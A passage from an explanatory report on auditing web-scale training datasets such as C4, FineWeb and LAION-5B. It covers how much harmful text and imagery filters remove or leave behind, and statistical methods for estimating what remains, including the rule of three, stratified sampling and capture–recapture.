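The share of sexual pages that the list caught depends on how many remain in C4, which is unknown. If the removed pages in the sexual clusters really were sexual, the list caught 9.3 million such pages (31% of about 30 million). That would be 96% of all sexual pages if 0.1% of the 365 million pages in C4 are also sexual, but only 72% if 1% are. Hundreds of pornographic websites among 15 million would be consistent with either estimate.

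Unlike with LAION-5B, researchers could still estimate how much harmful text C4's blocklist removed and how much it left, because the removed pages are public. They would need to label random samples of the removed and remaining pages by the same standard. Later researchers have used automatic classifiers to measure harmful text in the remaining pages, which partly answers the question.

### Whether to use a blocklist at all

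Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build datasets from the web. They argue that whether a word is offensive depends on the context and the speaker, and that people can write hateful or lewd text without using any listed word. They also expect that removing text by and about minorities will make language models work worse for those groups, although they did not train models to test this.

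The study's evidence is strong enough to reject C4's rule of removing a page of any length if it contains a single listed word. The evidence is less convincing against word lists in general, because the study did not compare the list with an alternative. A classifier would have made mistakes too, and might have confused minority dialects with offensive language.

The C4 creator whom Orr interviewed defended the list by saying that dataset creation is "all a matter of cost-benefit", and the team had neither the time nor the staff to curate the data by hand. A word list needs no labelled examples or special hardware, so a small team can run it over a billion pages. Anyone can also read the 403 entries on C4's list and see why a page failed, whereas a classifier's score is much harder to explain.

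These advantages make the list useful as a first pass, in which it marks pages and a more accurate method decides which to delete. In C4, a classifier would have had to check only about 30 million of the 395 million pages, or one in 13. The classifier could have kept the medical articles and the debates on same-sex marriage. O'Brien and colleagues' filter for weapons-related biology works in roughly this way. It also ignores documents with only one listed term, which makes it less likely to flag long texts.

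But using the list as a first pass can only correct wrongful removals. If a page contains no listed word, the classifier is never run on it, so the combined filter can't have higher recall than the list alone. A politely worded essay from Stormfront would still get through. Developers who care mainly about what remains have to run the classifier on the unmarked pages too, or at least on a random sample of them.

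C4's rule deletes any page that contains a listed word, so a longer list would catch more offensive text but also remove more harmless text. The Shutterstock list is no longer maintained, according to Hugging Face's *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, a successor with over 50,000 words in 75 languages.

Google's researchers softened the rule for mC4, a later multilingual version of the corpus. According to Elazar and colleagues, the Google team revised the word lists that had removed more than 10% of the pages in a language, and let through a random 0.1% of the pages with listed words. Nobody could release a sample of abuse images this way, but releasing a sample of offensive text also helps auditors. They can search the corpus for those pages and judge from them what the filter removed, without needing the discarded data.

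## Audits of newer filtered text corpora

Many developers now use other filters instead of C4's word list. Independent audits of one resulting corpus, FineWeb, suggest that it contains much less sexual material than the raw web, though more than C4. It also contains a good deal of harmful text that its filters never targeted. The audits report very different rates of harmful text, largely because they count different things.

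### Filtering by web address

After Dodge and colleagues showed how much harmless text C4's word list had removed, some developers stopped checking pages for offensive words. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) introduced another corpus built from Common Crawl. Its developers identified adult pages only by their URLs, blocking 4.6 million domains and scoring other URLs by the words in them. To explain this choice, they cited the removal of legal and medical text from C4 and research suggesting that classifiers remove too much text from minorities.

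Penedo and colleagues filtered adult and toxic content out of FineWeb by blocking listed web addresses. This method doesn't remove medical articles because of the words they use, but it misses pornographic stories and racist rants on unlisted sites. They warn that a significant number of FineWeb's documents could still be considered toxic or harmful.

Developers have not settled on one method for filtering harmful text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a survey of 55 technical reports on language models and their data, sorts the harm filters into eight types. According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), the makers of the Dolma corpus used classifiers trained to recognise hateful and sexual text. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss language model trained largely on FineWeb data, describes a classifier that scores documents in nine languages. The team removed the highest-scoring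 5% in each language, so the share removed would be the same whether 1% or 20% of the documents were toxic.

### Searching a whole corpus

One way to audit a corpus is to build an index of which documents contain each word and where. Most searches then take a fraction of a second. The auditor enters a list of terms and gets back the number of matching documents, with excerpts and web addresses.

For *What's in the Box?* (2021), Luccioni and Viviano could examine only 1% of Common Crawl's files. Elazar and colleagues later indexed whole corpora, including C4 and one with 1.4 trillion tokens, for *What's In My Big Data?* (2023).

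In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (August 2025), Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy described an index of 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb-2, FineWeb's multilingual companion. They also indexed an English subset of FineWeb in 95 parts, but searched only three, chosen at random. They searched for slurs, obscene words and phrases linked to misinformation.

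A search match is weak evidence of a page's content. Of the five top-ranked English results for the exact phrase "vaccines cause autism", only one clearly made that claim. Three covered court cases about it, and one answered the question with "No". A search for a derogatory term for transgender people returned an investment firm with a similar name, because the software reduces words to their stems. Exact-phrase searches also miss pages that make the same claim in other words.

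The number of matches depends heavily on the search settings. In the small Swiss German index, the same list of insults averaged 15 hits per term with exact matching and 520 with matching that tolerates misspellings. The software stops counting at 10,000 hits by default, and the averages for the three larger languages are all below that limit, so the true numbers are probably much higher.

A larger index later that year, described in *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025), covered 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens in the Apertus training data, most of them from FineWeb and FineWeb-2. About 662 million English documents contained a word from the list that C4's makers used. The indexing times and speeds imply roughly 5.3 billion English documents, so about one in eight had a listed word. C4's rule would have deleted most of those documents.

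Many of the matches are probably harmless. The most common English matches were "sex", "sexual" and "sexually". In French, three words produced 190 million hits, compared with about 203 million matching documents for the whole list. One was "péter", a mildly rude verb. The index strips accents, so this search would also have counted the name Peter.

Neither index gives a rate of harmful text, because nobody read enough of the matching pages to see how many were harmful. An index is more useful for finding where something distinctive, such as a known document, occurs in the corpus.

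### Labelling a sample of pages

The other main method is to run a classifier over a random sample of pages. The auditor defines each harm, and the classifier labels each page according to those definitions. The share of sampled pages with a given label is an estimate of that label's share in the whole corpus.

Mendu and colleagues used their GPT-4 Omni detector to audit a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The detector labelled a page "toxic" if it promoted harm and "topical" if it discussed a harmful subject neutrally, as a news report or a suicide-prevention page would.

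| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: false or biased claims | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: any of these | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The filters for C4 and FineWeb mainly targeted sexual content, and both corpora have much less of it than the raw web. FineWeb's rate is nearly twice C4's. Mendu and colleagues write that both corpora exclude pages with hateful and sexual keywords, but FineWeb's documentation describes only filtering by URL. A word list can catch sexual pages on sites missing from a URL blocklist, which may explain C4's lower rate. The corpora also cover different periods. C4 comes from a single month in 2019, and FineWeb from more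 than a decade of crawls.

FineWeb's overall rate of 3.9% is close to that of the raw web, partly because of pages about self-harm. Across the three datasets, 91% of the toxic self-harm pages concerned extreme dieting or suicidal thoughts, so a list of adult websites would not catch them.

FineWeb's filters could have removed many toxic pages and still left similar totals. Suppose a crawl has 1,000 pages, 41 of them toxic (4.1%), and the filters remove 600 pages, including 25 toxic ones. They have removed 61% of the toxic pages, but 16 of the remaining 400 pages, or 4%, are toxic. FineWeb's quality filters removed many shopping pages, which left a higher share of news and health pages.

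With a million pages sampled per corpus, chance affects these rates by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, but the detector's mistakes matter much more. Its results on the expert-labelled pages imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 5 or 6% of the non-toxic ones. It cannot have been wrong that often on the random samples, because it flagged only 2 to 4% of all pages there. The expert-labelled pages were evidently harder than average, and the detector's error rate on ordinary pages is unknown.

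The true rate of toxic pages in FineWeb could therefore fall within a wide range. If the detector caught 79% of toxic pages, as it did in the experts' set, and never flagged a harmless one, the rate would be 4.9%. If it caught the same share but wrongly flagged 2% of harmless pages, the rate would be about 2.5%.

Sampling can also miss rare material. If one page in ten million contained a particular kind of dangerous text, a million-page sample would most likely include none.

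### When safety classifiers disagree

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested how much the choice of classifier matters. They extracted sentences from about 100,000 English pages in Common Crawl, focusing on sentences that mentioned gender or regional origin. They ran four filters used on training data: a list of slurs, the Shutterstock list from C4, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also ran three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers for unsafe content.

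The four filters flagged nothing in 257,210 of the sentences. Each guardrail still judged between 3,921 (1.5%) and 10,800 (4.2%) of these unsafe.

The guardrails also flagged different kinds of content. About two-thirds of the sentences that Meta's Llama Guard flagged in this group concerned intellectual property or privacy, which the filters were not built to detect. Three-quarters of those flagged by MD-Judge, a guardrail from academic researchers, concerned toxicity or the portrayal of social groups. These 2,948 sentences were mostly the kind of content that filters are supposed to catch.

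The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60 with each other. Each had a kappa of about 0.50 with the Shutterstock word list, but only 0.34 and 0.30, respectively, with Llama Guard.

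Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They could also describe the harm of keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails had flagged.

The students' most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it gave practical information (76 cases). For example, Dolma's classifier had flagged a sentence describing how doctors examine warts. They also wanted to keep 54 sentences because removing them would exclude a political viewpoint. The harms they saw in keeping text included treating sex workers as commodities (41 sentences) and encouraging risky behaviour such as drug use (35). They gave reasons both for removing and for keeping advertisements for sex work, since they thought that removing some of them would make sex workers less visible.

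The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these figures do not show that filters are wrong nine times out of ten. The students also saw each sentence without the rest of its page, and they disagreed with each other about 15% of the time.

The study's comparisons between social groups should be read with similar care. The Shutterstock list flagged 77% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people, but both percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged. They are not the chance that an ordinary sentence about either group would be removed. The guardrails showed a gap in the same direction, and together the two gaps are good evidence of uneven treatment.

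### Propaganda and junk in web corpora

*Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl for websites linked to Russian and Chinese influence operations. These included the Pravda network, which uses AI tools to publish pro-Kremlin articles in huge numbers. Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

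Even if all 40,000 were in a single Common Crawl release, they would make up only about 0.002% of it. The researchers also searched the raw archive rather than a filtered corpus. Some of the pages they found had no article text, because many sites in a pro-China network called Glassbridge load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software does not run.

To test which articles a model had been trained on, they gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of known articles and checked whether it could continue them. It reproduced an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Its training data ended in December 2023, too early to test most Pravda articles.

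DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". The RT result is good evidence that the model was trained on that article, but the text could have come from a copy outside Common Crawl. The study does not show how much propaganda survives filtering.

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2 for the web addresses of outlets listed in a database of state and public media. They collected 118 million pages, which made up 0.2 to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl but 17.8% of all Uyghur pages.

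The count includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so it measures who published a page, not whether the page is false. Among the English pages from these outlets, the share from government-controlled ones rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last sharp rise to publishers blocking web crawlers, which affected independent outlets most. The mix of news in a corpus can therefore change substantially even if its filters stay the same.

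Some of the text left after filtering is useless. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a search for pages of machine-generated nonsense that website owners use to trap AI crawlers. The researchers checked two of FineWeb's crawls, which together contain 443 million documents. Common Crawl had captured 36 known trap pages in those crawls, and FineWeb's pipeline removed all but one. The researchers could calculate this because they knew which pages had gone into the pipeline, which auditors rarely know for harmful text.

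*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) combined searching with sampling. An AI agent explored the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb-2. It could count documents across the whole corpus but read no more than 300 of them. The agent wrote rules to pick out suspicious documents, and a native speaker then judged samples of the documents each rule selected.

The agent found about 1.4 million pages on two free hosting services that looked like a machine-generated content farm. The native speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled pages to be defective. The agent also found pornographic spam that the address filter had missed. All the spam pages contained at least three words from a profanity list, so a rule like C4's would have caught them.

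Each agent run cost less than $3, compared with about $90,000 to label every document with the same model. But when the same model simply read 300 documents whose language the software was unsure of, it found more confirmed problems than any agent run, for less than half the price. The native speaker's checks measured only precision, so nobody knows how much similar spam the rules missed.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

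Estimates of hateful text in Common Crawl differ by a factor of ten or more. Luccioni and Viviano found hate speech on 2 to 6% of pages, according to a summary by Altemir Marinas and colleagues. Mendu and colleagues put toxic text about hate and violence at 0.2%. For sexual content, the two estimates are close, at about 2% and 2.2%. The hate estimates most likely differ more because people disagree more about what counts as hateful than about what counts as sexually explicit. Mendu and colleagues, for instance, put neutral reports about hatred in a separate category.

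| Audit | What it counted | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What's in the Box?* | Hate speech | Page | 2–6% of Common Crawl |
| Mendu and colleagues | Text promoting any of five harms | Page | 3.9% of FineWeb |
| Altemir Mariñas and colleagues | Any word on C4's list | Document | About 12% of English training data |
| Stranisci and colleagues | Anything a guardrail called unsafe | Sentence | 1.5–4.2% of sentences that passed four filters |
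| Li and colleagues | Pages from state or public media | Page | 0.2–0.6% of English FineWeb, by crawl |
| Šuppa and colleagues | Pages on two hosting services | Document | 5.3% of Slovak FineWeb-2 |

A rate can change considerably with the unit counted. The Slovak content farm accounts for 5.3% of documents but 12.3% of words, because its pages are long. Rates by sentence and by page can differ even more. If 1% of sentences are harmful, 26% of 30-sentence pages will contain at least one when the harmful sentences are scattered at random, but only 1% of pages will when those sentences fill whole pages.

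The search method also affects how much state media an audit finds. Li and colleagues found that state media sites supplied 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues instead searched for passages that matched state-coordinated media on any site, and found them in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, another web corpus. Differences between the corpora may explain some of this eightfold gap, but matching text also finds articles that other websites have copied.

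The audits also differ in what their results imply about a filter. The abuse images in LAION-5B were illegal to possess, so even one was too many. None of these text audits had a category for material that is illegal to possess. The "illegal activities" category in the study by Mendu and colleagues covers text that promotes crimes such as fraud, and much of that text is legal to own. Hateful text is often legal too, and deciding what to remove requires judgement. FineWeb's makers describe no filter for false claims or state propaganda, so finding such text does not mean a filter failed. The nonsense pages are a failure of quality filtering, but they pose little direct danger.

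In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) propose that every dataset come with a safety report card showing how often each type of harm appears, using a shared set of categories. Shared categories would resolve some of the differences in how harm is defined, but the results would still depend on the classifier. Their own system scores each text from 0 to 5 with two classifiers and keeps the higher score to miss fewer harmful texts. A developer who used only one of those classifiers would report less harm in the same corpus.

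## Estimating how much a filter left behind

Nobody has measured recall, the share of prohibited material that the filter caught, for LAION-5B or C4. The audits of LAION-5B counted material that got through, while the main study of C4 looked at what its blocklist removed. Auditors can estimate how much prohibited material remains in a dataset from a sample or from the overlap between what two searches found. To calculate recall, they also need to know how much the filter caught.

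### The number LAION never published

LAION later matched 2,236 links in LAION-5B to hash lists, which is the best available figure for how many abuse images the dataset's original filter missed. The filter's recall would be 50% if it had caught 2,236 other abuse images, and 98% if it had caught 100,000.

LAION does not appear to have published how many items its filter caught. Schuhmann gave no total when he announced the smaller dataset, LAION-400M, in 2021, and the paper *LAION-400M* (2021) mentions removing illegal content without a count. Announcing LAION-5B for LAION in March 2022, Romain Beaumont wrote that the team had filtered out illegal content "to the possible extent". LAION added no figure when it responded to the Stanford findings in 2023, and in its 2024 release it counted only links that the filter had missed.

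A total of deleted images would not have been enough either, because many of them were harmless. LAION would also have needed the filter's precision:

caught = deleted × precision

If the filter deleted a million images, 100 of them would be abuse images at a precision of 0.01%, or 10,000 at 1%. LAION could have estimated the precision by comparing the deleted images with hash lists, but Schuhmann and colleagues did not save the raw data. Running the filter again on the same Common Crawl archives would recover only part of that data, because LAION took only links from the archives and many of the images have since gone offline.

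Schuhmann and colleagues reported 96.45% recall for their first classifier of sexual images, but the filter that deleted suspected abuse images was a different tool, so this figure does not show how much that filter missed.

Nobody has measured the recall of C4's blocklist, although it could be measured because Dodge and colleagues made the removed pages public. About 9.3 million of the removed pages were in largely sexual clusters, and the detector built by Mendu and colleagues labelled 0.5% of the remaining pages, or about 1.8 million, as toxic sexual content. A rough guess from these figures is that the blocklist caught about 84% of sexual pages.

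That guess uses two different definitions of a sexual page, and the detector's error rate on ordinary pages is unknown. Labelling 1,000 removed pages and 10,000 remaining ones by the same standard would give the filter's recall to within about four percentage points, if the rates turned out to be similar.

### What it means to find nothing in a random sample

The simplest way to estimate what remains is to check items at random. If the prevalence is p, a random item is harmless with probability 1 − p, and a sample of n items contains nothing prohibited with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest prevalence that is still reasonably compatible with an empty sample, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

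(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report an operation with no complications, as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate much above 3%, but cannot claim that the rate is zero.

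For LAION-5B, a sample that would sound large in most fields rules out very little:

| Random checks with no hits | Upper bound on prevalence | Upper bound for all of LAION-5B | Time at five checks a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1.8 million | 33 minutes |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 17,600 | 2.3 days |
| 7.8 million | 1 in 2.6 million | 2,250 | 18 days |
| 100 million | 1 in 33 million | 176 | 7.6 months |

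An auditor can use the same formula to plan how many checks to make. The 2,236 matched links are about one in 2.6 million entries, so an auditor would need about 7.8 million random checks for a 95% chance of hitting at least one. That would take 18 days at PhotoDNA's default limit, compared with 37 years for the whole dataset. If 30% of the links were dead, as Thiel told Hendrix, the auditor would need about 11 million checks, which would take 26 days.

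One hit would confirm that the dataset contained abuse images but would give only a very rough estimate of how many. In a sample of 7.8 million, each hit represents about 750 entries in the full dataset, and a single hit is consistent with a total of anywhere from about 20 to 4,200. To estimate the total to within 20%, an auditor would need about 96 hits. At this prevalence, finding that many would take 250 million checks, or 19 months.

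The rule also assumes that the auditor's tool detects every prohibited item. If the tool detects only a share r of them, the bound rises to 3/(r × n), so missing half of them doubles the bound. A hash list can match only catalogued images, so checking a random sample against one can't show how many uncatalogued prohibited images remain.

A classifier could look for the uncatalogued images, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless image in 10,000, a sample of 7.8 million would yield about 780 false alarms alongside perhaps three real cases. Someone with legal permission to view the images would have to review all the flagged ones.

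The draws must also be independent. A million pages from a few consecutive files of a crawl may come from a small number of websites, so an auditor learns less from them than from a million pages spread across the whole corpus.

If an auditor found no abuse images in a random sample of 10,000 from LAION-5B, the upper bound for the whole dataset would be 1.8 million. This would not be a reason to think that the dataset contains that many. If the true number were 2,236, a sample of that size would contain none 99.6% of the time, so the auditor would learn almost nothing new from finding none.

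Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, compare the rule of three with Bayesian methods, which combine the sample with prior knowledge. They warn that using the upper bound as a cautious estimate may backfire in further calculations, and they prefer being "candid" to being "conservative". A Bayesian audit of a new image dataset would start from the rates found in LAION-5B and similar collections. Its answer would depend on which earlier datasets the auditor considers similar, so the auditor should also report the plain 3/n bound.

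### Sampling where hits are likely

Auditors can find rare material much faster by looking where it is likely to be. Thiel's team searched for the neighbours of confirmed cases in the segment that MediaPost described, and 88 of the 1,954 neighbours with live links were known abuse images. PhotoDNA could check 1,954 links in under seven minutes. At the same speed, random checks would find about one known abuse image every six days, so finding 88 would take almost a year and a half.

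The hit rate among those neighbours was 4.5%, but it doesn't describe the dataset as a whole. Applied to all of LAION-5B, it would imply 263 million abuse images, which is absurd.

Auditors can correct for this with stratified sampling. They divide the dataset into parts, called strata, and take a random sample from each. They may check one part much more heavily than another, as long as they scale up each result separately:

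estimated total = (size of part A × hit rate in A) + (size of part B × hit rate in B)

Suppose a dataset has 100 million images, and a classifier gives 3 million of them a high unsafe score. An auditor checks a tenth of the high-scoring images and a hundredth of the others:

| Part | Images | Checked at random | Hits | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 3 million | 300,000 | 600 | 6,000 |
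| Low score | 97 million | 970,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Whole dataset | 100 million | 1.27 million | 610 | 7,000 |

Pooling the two samples, with 610 hits in 1.27 million checks, would give an estimate of 48,000 abuse images in the dataset, which is far too high. Counting only the high-scoring part would give 6,000 and miss a seventh of the total.

The correct estimate of 7,000 has a 95% margin of error of about 800. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of nearly 1,500. Most of the uncertainty comes from the low-scoring part, even though it contains far fewer abuse images, because each hit there stands for 100 images instead of 10.

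An auditor who checks too few images from the low-scoring part cannot put a useful limit on the total. If the auditor had checked only 97,000 of them and found nothing, then by the rule of three the low-scoring part could still contain up to 3,000 abuse images, half the estimate for the high-scoring part.

According to Beaumont, the classifier marked between 2.9% and 3.3% of the images as unsafe in each of LAION-5B's three language groups, which left about 5.7 billion images unmarked. Thiel's team concentrated on high-scoring images, and no published audit gives a hit rate for a random sample of the rest. To show that the unmarked images included fewer than 1,000 known abuse images, someone would have to check about 17 million unmarked images without a hit, which would take about 39 days.

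Finding exact copies of catalogued images did not require a sample, because LAION compared its stored hashes for the whole dataset with the lists. Random and stratified samples are still useful for altered copies and images that were not on any list, which this comparison could not find.

### Estimating the total from two overlapping lists

When ecologists cannot see all the animals in a population at once, they estimate its size with a method called capture–recapture. They catch some animals, mark them and release them, then catch a second group and count how many are already marked. If half of the second group is marked, the first catch probably included about half of the population. Epidemiologists apply the same method to incomplete lists of patients.

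Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of items on two lists, m the number on both, and N the unknown total. If the lists are independent, the share of the second list that is also on the first should be close to the first list's share of the whole population:

m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

LAION's clean-up provides a rough illustration. The Canadian and British hash lists together matched 1,147 entries, and Stanford's list matched 1,714. Subtracting the 2,236 removed links from the sum of these matches implies that about 625 entries were matched by both, though LAION did not publish that overlap.

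| | On Stanford's list | Not on Stanford's list |
|---|---|---|
| **On the Canadian or British list** | 625 | 522 |
| **On neither of those lists** | 1,089 | Unknown |

The formula gives N ≈ 1,147 × 1,714 / 625, or about 3,100. The unknown cell would then contain about 900 entries that none of the lists matched. On these figures, the two child-protection bodies' lists matched about 36% of the total, and Stanford's list matched about 54%.

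Chance alone would move the estimate of 3,100 by only about 130 in either direction. The assumptions affect it far more, so the figure is an illustration rather than a measurement.

The calculation assumes that no entry matched both the Canadian and British lists. This assumption hardly matters, because the British list matched only 18 entries. If all 18 were also on the Canadian list, the estimate would rise to about 3,200.

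The independence assumption is a much bigger problem. The blog Healthcare Economist gives the example of catching birds. If fat, old birds are easier to catch, the same ones tend to turn up in both catches, which makes the overlap m too large and the estimate too low. Abuse images probably also differ in how easily they are found, since a widely shared picture is more likely to be on every list than one that a single website hosted briefly.

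The lists also shared a source. LAION writes that the Stanford study used the same information from the Canadian centre as LAION did, and the centre may have added some of Stanford's finds to its own list. Both would increase the overlap between the lists and make the estimate too low.

The odds ratio expresses how strongly two lists are linked. It compares the odds of being on one list for entries that are on the other and for entries that are not. A value of 1 means that the lists are independent. The unknown cell then follows from the other three:

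unknown = odds ratio × 522 × 1,089 / 625

| Odds ratio | Entries on no list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 450 | 2,700 |
| 1 | 900 | 3,100 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 4,100 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 5,000 |

Two lists alone are not enough to calculate the odds ratio, because the calculation requires the unknown cell. Additional lists help. According to the National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling*, statisticians can model positive or negative dependence between captures, especially when there are several recaptures. LAION had three lists, but the British one produced only 18 matches, which is too few to be of much use.

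Other errors would make the estimate too high. Stanford's list included suspected images that nobody had confirmed. If 300 of its 1,714 matches were harmless and on neither of the other lists, the estimate would fall to about 2,600. Stanford also used a classifier to look for images that PhotoDNA had not recognised. These images are less likely to be on the other lists, which reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

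Missed matches have the same effect. Seber, Huakau and Simmons (2000), in *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches*, discuss lists of diabetics in which typing errors hide that two records belong to one person. They treat this like an animal that has lost its tag. Exact hashes fail similarly if the Canadian list contains one copy of a picture and LAION-5B contains a re-saved copy. Stanford may have caught the re-saved copy, but the Canadian list would not match it.

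Some of the biases therefore raise the estimate and others lower it, so their net effect is uncertain. The method also cannot count images that could not have appeared on any of the lists, such as an unreported image in a part of the dataset that Stanford never searched.

Still, the overlap helps in judging LAION's claim that 2,236 is an upper limit for the whole dataset. *The applications of capture-recapture models to epidemiological data*, a tutorial, warns that merging several lists and removing duplicates usually gives too low a count, because some cases are on none of the lists. LAION got 2,236 this way. Its lists shared only 625 entries, so they probably missed others, unless a large share of Stanford's suspected images were harmless.

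### What an auditor needs from the dataset's owner

Each method depends on information that the owner can record cheaply while building the dataset but often cannot recover later.

| To estimate | The owner has to provide |
|---|---|
| Recall | The removed items, or a random sample of them, as well as the released dataset |
| An upper bound from random checks | The number of items and a way to check any of them at random |
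| A stratified total | A score for every item, including the low-scoring ones |
| A total from overlapping lists | The number of items on each list and on each combination of lists |

LAION published its links and unsafe scores, which random and stratified sampling require. An auditor would still need legal access to a tool such as PhotoDNA. For a better overlap estimate, LAION would have to publish only seven counts: the number of entries matched by each of the three lists alone, by each pair and by all three. These counts would not identify any links.

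Recall is harder to estimate for images, because a dataset's maker cannot lawfully keep suspected abuse images for auditors to inspect. The maker could instead store a hash of each image before deleting it. A child-protection body could later compare those hashes with its list of known abuse images to count how many the filter had caught. Comparing the released images with the same list would give the number missed. This estimate would cover only catalogued images, which may be easier or harder for the filter to recognise than new ones.

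If a dataset is private, its owner has to run the checks or give an auditor access to its systems. An auditor without access could still choose which items the owner checks, for example by sending a list of random item numbers. This would stop the owner from picking a favourable sample, but the auditor would have to trust that the numbered items were the whole dataset and that the owner reported every hit.

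## How leftover material affects the trained model

An audit counts the items in a dataset but doesn't measure what a model trained on them can do. Researchers cannot lawfully test this by training models on CSAM, but they have trained models on different amounts of unsafe but legal images, and on different amounts of several kinds of text.

### Training one image model on several doses

*No Safe Dose* comes closest to such a test for images. The researchers began with 7.94 million pictures made by other image generators and used a classifier, LlavaGuard, to label each one as safe or unsafe. It marked 96,000 (1.2%) as unsafe, in nine categories including nudity, violence and weapons. The researchers then built versions of the dataset with different numbers of unsafe images and trained the same model on each for the same number of steps.

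Each trained model produced 10,000 images from 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 adversarial prompts, which were designed to draw out unsafe content. LlavaGuard evaluated the images.

| Training images | Unsafe images | Unsafe share | Views of unsafe images in training | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0 | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 310,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5% | 1.3 million | 25.5% |
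| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 2.5 million | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 310,000 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 310,000 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 2.5 million | 26.2% |

In the four large datasets, the share of unsafe outputs rose with the share of unsafe images but soon levelled off. Raising the share of unsafe images from 0 to 1.2% added 4 percentage points to the share of unsafe outputs, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one.

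Unsafe training images raised the rate of unsafe outputs only under adversarial prompts. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe regardless of the training data. With adversarial prompts, the rate rose from 18.3% for the model trained on no unsafe images to 29.2% for the model trained on 9.6% unsafe images. Testing these models only with ordinary prompts would therefore have shown no benefit from filtering.

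The effect also varied by subject. Weapons made up 37.5% of the original unsafe images, but raising the unsafe share from zero to 9.6% increased outputs in that category by only 0.8 points. Nudity made up 27.9%, and the same change increased nude outputs by 2.4 points. The researchers suggest that filtering works best for content a model can generate only if it was in the training data.

Three other classifiers gave quite different absolute rates. For the model trained on no unsafe images, the four classifiers' rates ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, but all four flagged more outputs as unsafe when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, and more again at 5%. The researchers also trained the 0% and 1.2% models five times each from different random starting points, and the average rates were 17.7% and 21.8%. Individual 0% models averaged between 14.5% and 19.3%, so a gap of two or three points between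 single models may be chance. That spread is itself uncertain, because the first row and first column of the published table of repeats contain the same numbers, which looks like a copying error.

### Share, count and exposure

A dataset with a larger share of unsafe images usually also contains a larger number of them. To separate the two effects, the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of 8 million and a dataset of 1 million. The model trained on the larger dataset produced 20.6% unsafe outputs, and the model trained on the smaller one produced 26.2%. When they instead kept the share at 1.2% and cut the dataset from 8 million to 1 million, the rate of unsafe outputs hardly changed. They concluded that the share matters, not the number. The rate was higher for the model trained on 100,000 images, which they attribute to that dataset's lack of variety.

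The comparison has a complication. Every model trained for 100,000 steps on 256 images at a time, which makes 25.6 million image views in total:

views of unsafe images = 25.6 million × unsafe share

A model with a training set of 8 million images was trained on each one about three times, and a model with a set of 1 million was trained on each one about 26 times. Both sets contained the same 96,000 unsafe images, so the first model was trained on unsafe images about 310,000 times and the second about 2.5 million times. As the paper acknowledges, the share of unsafe images in the training set and the number of times the model was trained on them rose together.

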